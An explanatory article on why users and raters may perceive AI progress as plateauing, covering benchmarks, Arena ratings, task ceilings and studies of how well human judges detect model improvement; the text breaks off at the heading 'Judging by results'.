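# Perceived AI Plateaus: When Users and Raters Cannot See Further Improvement

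## What a perceived plateau is and why it can mislead

A perceived plateau is the impression that AI models have stopped improving, whether or not they have. It mostly concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and usually comes from using them. People give a new version their usual requests, and the answers look much like the old ones. The impression became common in late 2024, came back when OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in 2025, and persists. A database specialist blogging as way0utwest wrote in *Today's AI* (2026) that four successive versions of Anthropic's Sonnet model seemed "the same to me", while accepting that the newer ones did better on tests.

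People who report a plateau may be right, but they might also report one if AI were improving quickly. Older models may already have answered everyday requests well, so the gains may be in work that most people never ask for and could not judge.

### Slowdown headlines and a record-breaking model

In November 2024 Reuters, Bloomberg and The Information reported that leading AI companies were getting disappointing returns from training ever larger models, according to Booth's *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (2024). OpenAI's unreleased Orion had improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, and Google staff described similar trouble with the next version of Gemini. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the field, told Booth that it had "hit a wall". In December Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the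 New York Times that "everyone in the industry is seeing diminishing returns", in a story that The Star ran as *Is tech industry already on cusp of artificial intelligence slowdown?* (2024).

On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, meaning it works through intermediate steps before answering. Willison's *Live blog* (2024) records the company's charts as they appeared on screen, and Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* lists further results. The earlier scores below are for o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, except the FrontierMath score, which is for existing models in general.

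| Test | Content | Before | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 78.0% | 87.7% |
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | real problems in open-source software | 48.9% | 71.7% |
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics | 2% | 25.2% |
| ARC-AGI | visual puzzles that people find fairly easy | 32% | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing |

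For the last result, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, ran the test itself rather than relying on OpenAI's report. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) calls the outcome "a genuine breakthrough", but notes that o3 still failed some very easy tasks and that OpenAI had trained it on most of the public practice puzzles.

The Wall Street Journal's AI story that day, Seetharaman's *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (2024), was about the delays to GPT-5. Both pieces of news could be true, because training on more text could be bringing smaller gains while a newer method, in which models learn from their own trial and error, was bringing large ones. According to the New York Times story, the newer method worked only where answers are clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and programming. If so, we would expect large gains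 on the tests in the table and much smaller ones in ordinary conversation.

The reaction was muted partly because hardly anyone could use o3. OpenAI gave safety researchers access and, as Willison recorded, planned to release the model some time after the end of January. The version it released in April 2025 was not the one ARC Prize had tested.

### Lovely's essay

In TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (8 January 2025), the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that progress had not stalled but had "just become invisible to most people". In June 2023 the best model scored barely above chance on the hardest set of PhD-level science questions. By September 2024 o1 had outscored human experts on them, and o3 then added roughly ten points. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Lovely also cited an experiment in which METR, a group that evaluates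 AI systems, gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning tasks. The agents did better when both had two hours. The median engineer did better over longer periods, though at eight hours the best agents still beat more than a third of the experts.

Lovely argued that most people would miss all this because they do not do graduate-level science or fix large software projects. They would notice, however, that a chatbot still could not count the letters in "strawberry". In a companion post, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (2025), Lovely recalled writing the previous June that AI had improved only marginally since GPT-4, and called that view wrong. Piper (2025) made much the same case that month in *It's getting harder to measure just how good AI is getting*.

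The essay originally cited a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, which reported that materials scientists who worked with AI discovered 44% more materials. In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT declared that it had no confidence in the paper's data or in the truth of its findings, and TIME later cut the reference. The test scores do not depend on that paper, so the claim that progress was invisible still stands. But although the corrected essay still mentions "some evidence" that AI had already begun to speed up science, it no longer cites the study that supplied that evidence.

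### Benchmarks, blind comparisons and Arena scores

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The most common kind has questions that never change and known answers, so anyone can give a 2023 model and a 2026 model the same test and score them without relying on personal judgment. Here, "measured capability" means how well a model does on such tests. But Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chatbot Arena* that the questions are not open-ended, that the answers can leak into later models' training data, and that many real tasks have no single correct answer to check against.

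Their alternative was to ask people. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types any request and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor votes for one of them, or for "tie" or "both are bad", and only then learns which models wrote them. This blind comparison is meant to stop a model's reputation from swaying the vote. Visitors can also pick models by name, but those votes do not count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

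Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired contests. It gives every model a rating and picks the ratings that best fit the recorded wins and losses. On the scale that chess players use, the expected score of model A against model B, counting a tie as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or about 91%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 20 gives 53%, which a casual user could hardly tell from a coin toss. Only the differences carry meaning. Add 500 points to every model and each prediction stays the same, so an Arena score shows which model people prefer and cannot show whether they find either one any good.

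### Capability, scores and impressions

A model's capability, its test scores and people's impressions of it are different things. Capability can't be observed directly, and test scores are imperfect evidence of it. A score can rise without any improvement in the model because the questions leaked, or stay flat despite improvement because the model already gets everything right. Impressions also depend on factors such as what people ask the model to do and what they expected beforehand. Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, told Booth that people at OpenAI and Anthropic had hoped for a model that could already write a PhD thesis, so one that was merely better felt "anti-climactic".

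Users can prefer newer models to older ones by a wide margin and still be no more satisfied with the answers they get. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed Arena's blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Models improved so much in that period that one drawn from the final month's contests would be expected to score about 78% against one drawn from the first month's. Yet voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time at the start and 20.6% at the end.

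To find out why, Chen and colleagues looked at 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose among returning voters, so changes in who was voting cannot fully explain the increase. It still rose after controls for the language, subject and difficulty of the request. When voters did pick a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model as often at the end as at the start, so they had become harder to please but could still see which answer was better. The log contains no text, so harder requests that the controls missed could account for some of the increase, and the data cannot separate higher standards from closer reading. Even so, this is good evidence that general satisfaction can stay flat through a period of large and visible improvement.

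### The argument in steps

The explanation that Lovely and Piper gave informally comes to this:

1. Most requests are easy, and existing models already handle them well.
2. On these requests a better model cannot give a noticeably better answer.
3. Hard requests leave room for a better answer, but most people do not make them and could not judge the result.
4. So most people's impressions flatten whether or not capability keeps growing.

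Therefore a felt plateau is weak evidence of a real one.

Either of two limits can hide an improvement in a model. The first is the task ceiling, the point past which a more able model cannot give a noticeably better answer to a given request. For example, once a model reliably answers "Lima" when asked for the capital of Peru, no other model can do better on that request. The second is the judge's limit, the point past which a particular judge cannot tell which of two answers is better. Someone who knows no chemistry and reads two accounts of a reaction mechanism, one correct and one subtly wrong, may have nothing to go on except which sounds more confident.

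Reports of a plateau are weak evidence of a stall in capability when people would be almost as likely to make them without one. Suppose, for illustration, that people would report a plateau with probability 0.9 after a real stall and 0.7 while models were improving only on hard tasks. Someone who started at even odds should then put the chance of a stall at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%. If the second probability were 0.2, the same reports would justify about 82%. The premises matter because they raise that second probability. The reports are still some evidence of a stall, and rather stronger evidence that answers to everyday requests are no longer getting noticeably better.

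None of the premises can be assumed to hold in every case. Lovely conceded that ordinary users still often met false statements and basic failures of reasoning. A model that stopped miscounting the letters in a word would have looked better to everyone, so progress in early 2025 was invisible partly because models improved at hard tasks while staying bad at a few simple ones. The database specialist way0utwest found that Anthropic's small Haiku models often worked as well as its large Opus models on focused tasks, which is what a task ceiling would produce. But way0utwest was also as likely to get poor results as great ones, which leaves room for improvement. On the judge's limit, Chiang and colleagues found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters, but their data stop in January 2024, when fewer answers had faults that only an expert could find.

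The argument also doesn't show that progress continues. It would hold equally well if every laboratory had stopped improving its models in 2024, because it concerns only how much people's impressions can reveal. The case for continued progress has to come from elsewhere, and in this instance it did. About a year after the slowdown stories, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz suggested to Hassabis that the doubts "seem to have been settled for now". Hassabis replied that DeepMind had never shared them and had been "a bit puzzled" by the question, although he had told the New York Times in December 2024 that "we are no longer getting the same progress".

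A perceived plateau can have other explanations. Progress may really have slowed, as Marcus argued in 2024. Models may be improving on tests without becoming more useful in practice, in which case users are right about what matters to them. Or the votes may be misleading because raters reward length, formatting and a pleasant manner. Arena tries to remove part of that effect with style control, a statistical correction for an answer's length and formatting.

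## Everyday requests that leave little room for improvement

What people ask determines whether most requests are easy and whether a better model could noticeably improve on the answers. A simple factual question has a very low task ceiling, while no model is near the ceiling for "Design a cheaper battery." A wedding speech is harder to place because there is no correct speech, and whether a more able model could write a noticeably better one depends on who is listening.

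A model can also give the best possible answer on one try and a worse one on the next. So even when no better answer exists, a new model can improve on an old one by giving the best answer more often. People who call chatbots good enough for everyday use are usually thinking of the typical answer, which can be good enough even when the failure rate could still fall a lot.

### Cowen's consumption basket

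In *A consumption basket approach to measuring AI progress*, published on Marginal Revolution in July 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen proposed a measure of AI progress that accounts for everyday use. It copies how statisticians track the cost of living, by pricing a basket of what households buy. AI tests, by contrast, often consist of problems chosen for their difficulty, such as those of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Cowen's 2025 basket held standard legal advice, homework, travel plans, recipe changes and talking through personal problems. He would weight progress on each by the time people spend on it or, preferably, by what they would pay for it.

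Cowen strongly suspected that this measure would show "staggeringly high" progress since late 2022, much higher than on many hard tests, because models had become so much better at ordinary tasks. He also strongly suspected that it would show much less future progress than people expect, because many of the answers were already so good.

An example with invented numbers shows how both could be true. Suppose that 80% of requests are easy, 15% are medium and 5% are hard, and that a newer model does better than an older one on all three.

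| Kind of request | Share of use | Older model succeeds | Newer model succeeds | Contribution to the overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 95% | 97% | 1.6 points |
| Medium | 15% | 80% | 88% | 1.2 points |
| Hard | 5% | 10% | 50% | 2.0 points |
| All, weighted by use | 100% | 88.5% | 93.3% | 4.8 points |

Scores on a test made only of hard tasks rise by 40 points, while the success rate weighted by how often people make each request rises by less than five. For someone who never makes a hard request, the gain is about three points.

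Suppose a model from late 2022 had succeeded on 60% of the easy requests, 30% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, for a weighted success rate of 52.5%. Going from that model to the older model in the table would have raised the weighted rate for users by 36 points, but the hard test score by only 10. Everyday users would have had most of their improvement early, and very little while the test scores were rising fastest.

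However, this result depends partly on treating all requests as equally important. People would presumably pay more for a hard task done well than for another recipe. If a hard request is worth ten times as much as any other, weighted success rises from 64% to 80%. Cowen's preferred weights could therefore make recent progress look much larger than a simple count of requests would.

Cowen gave the example of legal advice, which "cannot improve very much" once the answer is correct. This is truer of a routine question about a notice period than of a dispute, where a good lawyer might spot a claim the client had not thought of.

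### What people ask chatbots to do

The best public evidence on what people ask chatbots comes from the companies that run them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used software to sort a representative sample of conversations by topic. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80%, and computer programming for 4.2%. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total by July 2025, and work's share kept falling until the end of that year, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026).

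The same three topics still led in the second quarter of 2026. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the fastest-growing use is multimedia, such as making and analysing images, at 7.8% of messages. At work, people were more than twice as likely to want ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task as they were outside work, where they mostly asked questions. The newest release, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026. It excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use.

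Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, gets more technical requests. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) classified 35% of February conversations on its website as computer and mathematical tasks, which are mostly programming. Its June report (Anthropic, 2026) sorted conversations by what they produced, and about a sixth produced code or other technical work. The two figures can differ because a conversation about code can end in an explanation.

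For its January report, Anthropic (2026) also had Claude estimate how long a competent professional would need for each task without AI. The average was 3.1 hours, and even help with everyday personal matters averaged 1.8 hours. A minority of very long tasks could be raising these averages, and Claude's estimates may be too high. Still, the estimates do not suggest that users mostly ask trivia questions.

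None of these figures measures difficulty directly. Renaming a variable counts as programming but is very easy, while a question about combining two medicines counts as practical guidance and may be hard. As a rough estimate, 5% to 15% of messages on ordinary ChatGPT accounts are demanding, as are perhaps a sixth to a third of conversations with Claude. These estimates support the claim that most requests are fairly easy. The example's figure of 5% hard requests looks low but plausible for ChatGPT, and too low for Claude.

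The claim about ceilings has less support. Unlike most factual questions, requests for writing and practical guidance, two of the three largest uses, often have no correct answer. In the Arena votes that Chen and colleagues analysed, visitors preferred newer models by a wide margin on requests they chose themselves. So as late as August 2024, many ordinary answers still had visible room for improvement, though it is harder to say how much of that room remains.

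### Raffel's case that models may be good enough

Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, suggests that language models could plateau as airliners did. Before the Boeing 747, planes had been getting faster and larger for years, and Boeing's main project was a supersonic plane. Some sixty years later, most airliners still resemble the 747 because supersonic flight turned out to be too expensive and too loud. Raffel cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training the leading models is growing about fivefold a year. Yet someone who wants a taco recipe doesn't need a model that can settle Paul Erdős's mathematical conjectures.

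The airliner example illustrates a limit set by cost. Passengers would notice a transatlantic flight that took half as long, but too few would pay for it. The taco recipe is a better example of a task ceiling, because a more capable model may be unable to improve it noticeably, however much users would pay.

Raffel also retells how the programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to fix a small fault in an app's interface. Fable built a system for running the app and taking screenshots before it changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better, and asks what the extra capability offers "other than the ability to be lazy". But not having to supply the tools has some value, and would count as progress on Cowen's preferred measure. The repaired app would look the same either way, so anyone who judged only by the result would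 see no difference between the models.

Raffel suspects that a model much smaller than today's leading ones would be good enough for many tasks. He mentions reports that some small open models already work well as coding agents on modest home computers. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. If Raffel is right, progress on everyday requests will increasingly mean getting the same answer from a cheaper model, which users may not experience as progress. The essay is openly speculative, though, and does not measure how often models succeed at everyday requests.

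### How often models fail at easy requests

Anthropic tried to measure this for its January report by having Claude judge whether each conversation had succeeded. Anthropic put the success rate at 67% overall, 78% for help with personal life, and 61% for software development. Tasks that required less than a high-school education succeeded 70% of the time, and college-level tasks 66%. At face value, easy requests succeed well below the 95% rate in the example.

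The exact rates deserve little weight. Anthropic says these measures are accurate only in their general direction, and the conversations date from November 2025, just before it released Opus 4.5. People also choose which tasks to bring to a chatbot, and may bring harder versions of the same task once they have a better model. But the gap between simple and college-level tasks is much smaller than we would expect if failures came mostly from a lack of ability.

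Users probably cause some failures. In the February data, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were three to five percentage points more likely to succeed than newer users, depending on the controls. The longer-term users may have learned to write better requests, or people who got poor results may have left. Either way, a more capable model can make up for only part of what a vague request leaves out.

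Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested reliability more directly in *Humanity's First Exam*. The Google team wrote questions that people find easy and that leading models sometimes get wrong. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. At least three out of four people had to answer each of the 136 original questions correctly for it to be included. The team then added three close variants of each, for instance by changing names or the layout of a picture, and had 18 models answer all 544 questions six times.

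On a single try, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The four people who attempted each original question were right 90.8% of the time, so the best models were already doing better than a typical person. The stricter score is the chance that a model gets all four versions of a question right four times each, or sixteen out of sixteen. The top five averaged 85.8% on that score.

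To calculate it, let c be the number of correct answers a model gave in its six tries at one version. The chance that four tries drawn at random from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. With six correct answers the chance is 1. With five it is 5/15, so a single slip cuts it to a third. Multiplying the chances for the four versions gives the score for that set of questions.

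A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would be right on all sixteen tries only 61% of the time. The leading models did better because they tended to fail repeatedly on a few questions and answer the rest correctly every time. Small differences on single tries still became large ones on the stricter score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points when every answer had to be right. Refusals to answer, which counted as failures, explain about four points of the larger gap.

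Models can still improve on some easy questions, but we cannot tell from the exam how common such questions are, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had failed on it. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and most chatbot requests do not involve a picture. On the text-only questions, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% by the stricter measure. These scores are closer to perfect than their scores on images, but most of the models still had room to improve.

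### Why one user would not notice a halved failure rate

Suppose someone makes ten requests a day, and a new model cuts the failure rate from 4% to 2%. If they try each model for a week, they can expect about three failures from the old one and one or two from the new one. Chance can easily hide this difference. About one time in three, the new model will fail at least as often as the old one.

Keeping a record would help, but it would have to be long. To have an 80% chance of telling the two models apart at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, the user would need to send about 1,140 requests to each, which would mean using each in turn for nearly four months. Hardly anyone would do this, and this figure assumes that the user recognises every failure.

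A company that handles a million requests a day would see failures fall from 40,000 to 20,000, provided it could identify them. But 20,000 failures a day would still include plenty of ridiculous ones for people to post online. Kelly and colleagues began their work by collecting widely shared posts of this kind that appeared after companies released new models. A reputation based on such examples may not improve at all when the failure rate halves.

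### When people hand over longer tasks

The same improvement is much easier to notice in a long task. If a job takes twenty steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 96% of the time completes 44% of jobs, and at 98% it completes 67%. Real systems can catch and repair some of their mistakes, so the true figures would differ, but a user who delegates whole jobs is far more likely to notice the gain than one who asks for recipes.

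People may not keep making the same requests, which is a problem for the prediction that everyday progress will be small. Cowen accepted that baskets change, and that the measured rate of progress depends on whether one uses the old basket or the new. If the mix of requests in the table shifted to 50% easy, 25% medium and 25% hard, the newer model's advantage would be 13 points instead of 4.8. Yet a user who changed model and mix at the same time would see the success rate fall from 88.5% to 83%, and might well conclude that AI had got worse, although the newer model is better at every kind of request.

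Anthropic reported in June 2026 that most use of Claude had been conversational a year earlier, but that sessions increasingly consisted of long tasks Claude carried out largely by itself. A typical chat that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical session that produces one in Claude Code, a tool for delegating work to Claude, contains a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions also ran on Opus, Anthropic's more capable class of model, 54% of the time, compared with 10% for ordinary conversations.

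Experience may push people the same way. Anthropic found that users' prompts took almost one more year of schooling to understand for each year since they had signed up, though the earliest users may have been more technical from the start. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that after six months on ChatGPT, people were sending 50% more messages a day than when they joined and had tried twice as many kinds of task. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the number of kinds of task a person has tried cannot fall, and a new kind isn't necessarily harder.

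The average chat has not become more demanding. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on Claude's website, and the schooling needed to understand the prompts fell slightly, from 12.2 to 11.9 years. Anthropic attributes the change partly to casual users joining and partly to programmers moving to other products. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) likewise suggests that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT.

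Cowen's prediction of slow progress therefore seems most likely to hold for people who use AI only as a chatbot. Their requests are about as easy as before, so they would have little reason to report an improvement. People who hand over whole jobs should notice much more improvement, unless they raise the difficulty of those jobs as fast as the models improve.

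## Improvements that exceed the judge's expertise

A harder task gives a better model more room to do better work, but the person who set the task still has to recognise the improvement. According to the third premise, most people could not. This depends on the judge's limit, though the ability to tell a better answer from a worse one fades gradually rather than stopping at a fixed point.

### A simple model of an imperfect judge

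Suppose that answer A is better than answer B by an amount D. A judge forms an impression of each answer's quality, and each impression contains a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. The judge then picks whichever answer seems better. Because the variances of independent errors add up, the error in the comparison has a standard deviation of s√2, and the chance of picking A is

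Φ(D / (s√2))

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

When D = 1, an expert with s = 1 picks the better answer 76% of the time, and a layperson with s = 5 only about 56% of the time. The layperson would need D = 5 to match the expert. So if each new version of a model improves by one unit, the layperson can distinguish versions five releases apart about as well as the expert can distinguish consecutive versions.

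This is a problem for the premise, because if s never changed, improvements would add up until even the layperson noticed, and the limit would only delay people's impressions of progress. For impressions to stay flat, answers must also become harder to judge as models improve. That is plausible, because early models made gross mistakes and later models make subtler ones, but it needs evidence.

The formula also assumes that errors are random. If they are, many poor judges can replace a good one, and the average rating of 25 such laypeople would be as accurate as the expert's. But judges may share a preference for a feature that does not make an answer better. If this preference adds b units to the worse answer's rating, D − b replaces D in the formula. With D = 1, b = 2 and s = 1, judges pick the better answer only 24% of the time, and adding more judges makes the wrong verdict more likely.

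### Machine translation and human parity

This problem arose in machine translation years before it did in chatbots. Microsoft claimed in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. The paper defined parity as having no statistically significant difference between the scores that people gave to human and machine translations. Poor judges make this kind of parity easier to reach, because the noise in their scores can hide a real difference. Microsoft's judges were bilingual crowd workers, who do small tasks for pay online, and they rated sentences one at a time.

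*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) tested whether expertise mattered by having two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology rank the same translations. On articles first written in Chinese, the human version scored 2.25 and Microsoft's system 1.20 in the professionals' rankings, a clear difference. In the researchers' rankings, the scores were 1.32 and 0.94, and the difference was not statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more, at 0.25 against 0.13 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Five people is a very small sample, and 0.25 is not much agreement for experts. But the researchers knew both languages well, so most users of a translation tool would presumably have been worse at telling the human and machine translations apart.

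Professionals could also miss the difference if they saw too little of the text. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators which version better expressed the meaning of the original. On single sentences, they chose the human version in 86 of the 189 cases where they had a preference, if anything slightly favouring the machine version. On whole articles, they chose the human version in 104 of 178 cases, a statistically significant majority. In one six-sentence article about an app, the human translator used the name "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A reader who sees one sentence at a time is unlikely to notice this inconsistency. A judge's s therefore depends on the conditions of judging as well as on the judge.

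Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, ran a much larger comparison on translations from a 2020 competition. Crowd workers and professional translators rated the same Chinese-to-English translations from 0 to 6. These are some of the average scores:

| Translation | Crowd workers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 | 4.34 |
| Human B | 5.03 | 4.29 |
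| VolcTrans, the professionals' favourite machine | 5.04 | 4.03 |
| THUNLP, the crowd's favourite machine | 5.11 | 3.98 |
| Online-B, last with both groups | 4.83 | 3.89 |

The crowd could pick out the weakest system but saw almost no differences among the better translations. The professionals rated both human translations well ahead. When a separate group of professionals marked every error, counting five points for most major errors and one for most minor ones, the human translations averaged about 3.5 error points a segment and the best machine translation 5.0. In the competition's own ratings, crowd workers had scored only one human translation and ranked it last of nine, and their ranking correlated negatively with the professionals'. That contrast exaggerates the effect of expertise, because the competition's crowd workers compared each translation with an English reference translation,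 not the Chinese original.

Some of the crowd's errors were systematic. For English to German, the crowd ranked two ordinary human translations highest but placed a third, which linguists had deliberately reworded, below two machine translation systems. The professionals ranked it above every machine system. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check, which is the kind of shared preference that b represents.

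There is also some evidence that translations became harder to judge as they improved. Läubli and colleagues note that earlier research on systems from 2012 found crowd workers good enough to evaluate machine translation on their own. By 2020 they no longer were, at least for the best systems. The comparison is rough because the experiments differed, but this change is what we would expect if s grows as mistakes become subtler.

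With recent models, even people who read both languages fluently have this problem. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Last Translation Benchmark*, collected thousands of passages that most leading systems translate badly. One example is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record", for which Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a Czech word for female nurses. Twenty-two fluent annotators rated translations of 317 such passages, first unaided and then with a note on what to check. Unaided, they gave the human translations 81.4 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.0. With the notes, the scores were 90.8 and 68.1, so the gap grew from about 4 points to 23.

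The annotators had the language skills to see these mistakes but apparently often overlooked them or thought them minor. However, the same people wrote the notes and the human translations, so the notes may have steered annotators towards faults that matter less than they seemed to. Contributors also chose the passages because models fail on them, so the result is weak evidence about typical emails or news stories.

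### Readers who could not tell, and did not know it

An older experiment shows how a method of judging models can stop detecting progress. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 untrained readers whether short stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a language model. Readers were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2, and 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing, when it was its successor, GPT-3. Another 1,170 readers got brief training first, but the most effective kind, three practice texts with explanations, raised accuracy to only 55%.

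GPT-3 fooled the readers more often than GPT-2 did, so in that sense they registered the improvement. They could hardly have registered the next one, because their accuracy was already at chance. GPT-3 still made factual errors and contradicted itself, but when Clark and colleagues examined a sample of the readers' explanations, they found nearly twice as many comments on form, such as spelling and tone, as on content. But telling whether a person or a model wrote a text is a different task from telling whether the text is good, and a recipe by GPT-3 may sometimes have been as good as a person's.

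By 2025, some people were extremely good at telling AI-written articles from human ones. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave annotators a set of articles, half of them written by newer models. Four people who did not use AI for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but also mislabeled about half of the human ones. Five people who often used it for writing caught 93% and rarely mislabeled a human article. The majority vote of those five was wrong on one of 300 articles. Russell and colleagues did not train them, but recruited four of the five because their backgrounds resembled that of an early top performer, so the result doesn't show how well the average regular user would do.

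The people who were guessing did not seem to know it. They rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, not far below the 4.4 of those who were nearly always right. Someone who says a new model is no better than the old one may likewise be quite sure, but their confidence is weak evidence that they could have seen a difference.

Skill at judging one model's work may not carry over to the next. One of the five good judges recognized at least 87% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as AI-written. The same judge recognized only 17% of those by o1-pro, a reasoning model, and none after the researchers had o1-pro disguise its style. The other four judges were still right almost every time.

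### The same improvement before trained and general readers

The most useful experiment for testing the premise would show an improvement in AI to experts and laypeople and compare how much each group noticed. Two studies of literary writing come close. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) asked graduates of creative writing programmes to write up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Chatbots did the same from instructions and examples. The study then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on individual authors' complete works and had it try again. In blind comparisons, 28 readers with creative writing degrees and 516 college-educated general readers chose the better-written excerpt.

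*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) has a similar design and decides each comparison by majority vote. Its figures for writing quality follow.

| Readers | Preferred the human over the prompted AI | Preferred the human over the fine-tuned AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 82.7% | 37.8% | −44.9 points |
| General readers | 44.0% | 31.1% | −12.9 points |

Both groups noticed that the AI had improved, but the trained writers' choices shifted more than three times as much. If we assume that both groups were responding to the same gain in quality, putting these percentages into the formula gives the general readers an s between three and four times the trained writers'. This is good support for the premise, although training a model on one author's books is a special kind of improvement and may not resemble the improvements in a new release.

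Random error cannot explain why the general readers leaned towards the AI's writing before it improved. A large s would have brought them close to 50%, but still slightly in favour of the human writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the lean towards the AI as a distinct preference, not mere noise. The trained readers may have been reacting partly to signs of AI authorship. They marked down excerpts that detection software recognised as machine-written, and clichés explained part of this penalty. After fine-tuning, the software rarely recognised the AI's excerpts and the penalty largely disappeared.

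The general readers were also not clearly wrong. Someone who misses a mistranslated drug dose has made a mistake whatever they think of the text, but someone who enjoys a story that a novelist finds trite has arguably judged it correctly for their own purposes. The gap between the two groups on fiction therefore partly reflects taste, and a company that improved its model only by the experts' standard might not improve it for most of its customers.

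### Experts at their own limit

Experts can also miss possible improvements. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors could edit AI-drafted answers to patients' questions before approving them. They changed only 34 of 144, mostly to shorten them. Perhaps the other 110 were about as good as such answers can be, which would be a task ceiling. The doctors may also have overlooked improvements or been content with a reasonable draft. One of them worried that the AI's answers "can manipulate our thinking". To tell these explanations apart, other doctors would have to compare the drafts with answers written from scratch.

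Judging research may be harder still, because nobody knows yet how the research will turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. When two researchers independently compared the same two proposals, they preferred the same one only 53% of the time, close to chance. The researchers then discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores. For judgments in which they reported strong confidence after discussion, agreement with researchers outside the pair rose to 68%.

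For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would choose the higher-scored proposal 77% of the time. A stricter method, which uses only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83%. The best AI model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the higher-scored proposal 60% of the time.

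These are rates of agreement, and accuracy could be higher or lower. If two judges each pick the better proposal with probability p and make independent errors, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

because they agree when both are right and when both are wrong. Agreement of 53% would then mean that each is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% would mean about 87%. So researchers who seem to be guessing may be doing a little better than that. But if they share the same mistaken assumptions, they can agree often and still be wrong, and no amount of agreement would reveal it.

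According to Baig and colleagues, recordings of the discussions show that some disagreements came from errors. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems behave, and 21% from different views on how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. Better judges would misread fewer proposals, but people who want different things from research may never agree on which proposal is better.

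Experts can still see weaknesses that polished writing could hide from others. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI research proposals with papers by human researchers without knowing which was which. The AI proposals fell short of the human papers least in presentation and most in expected chance of success. Someone outside the field could judge presentation fairly well but would have little basis for estimating the chance of success, so they would probably see a much smaller gap.

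### Judging by results

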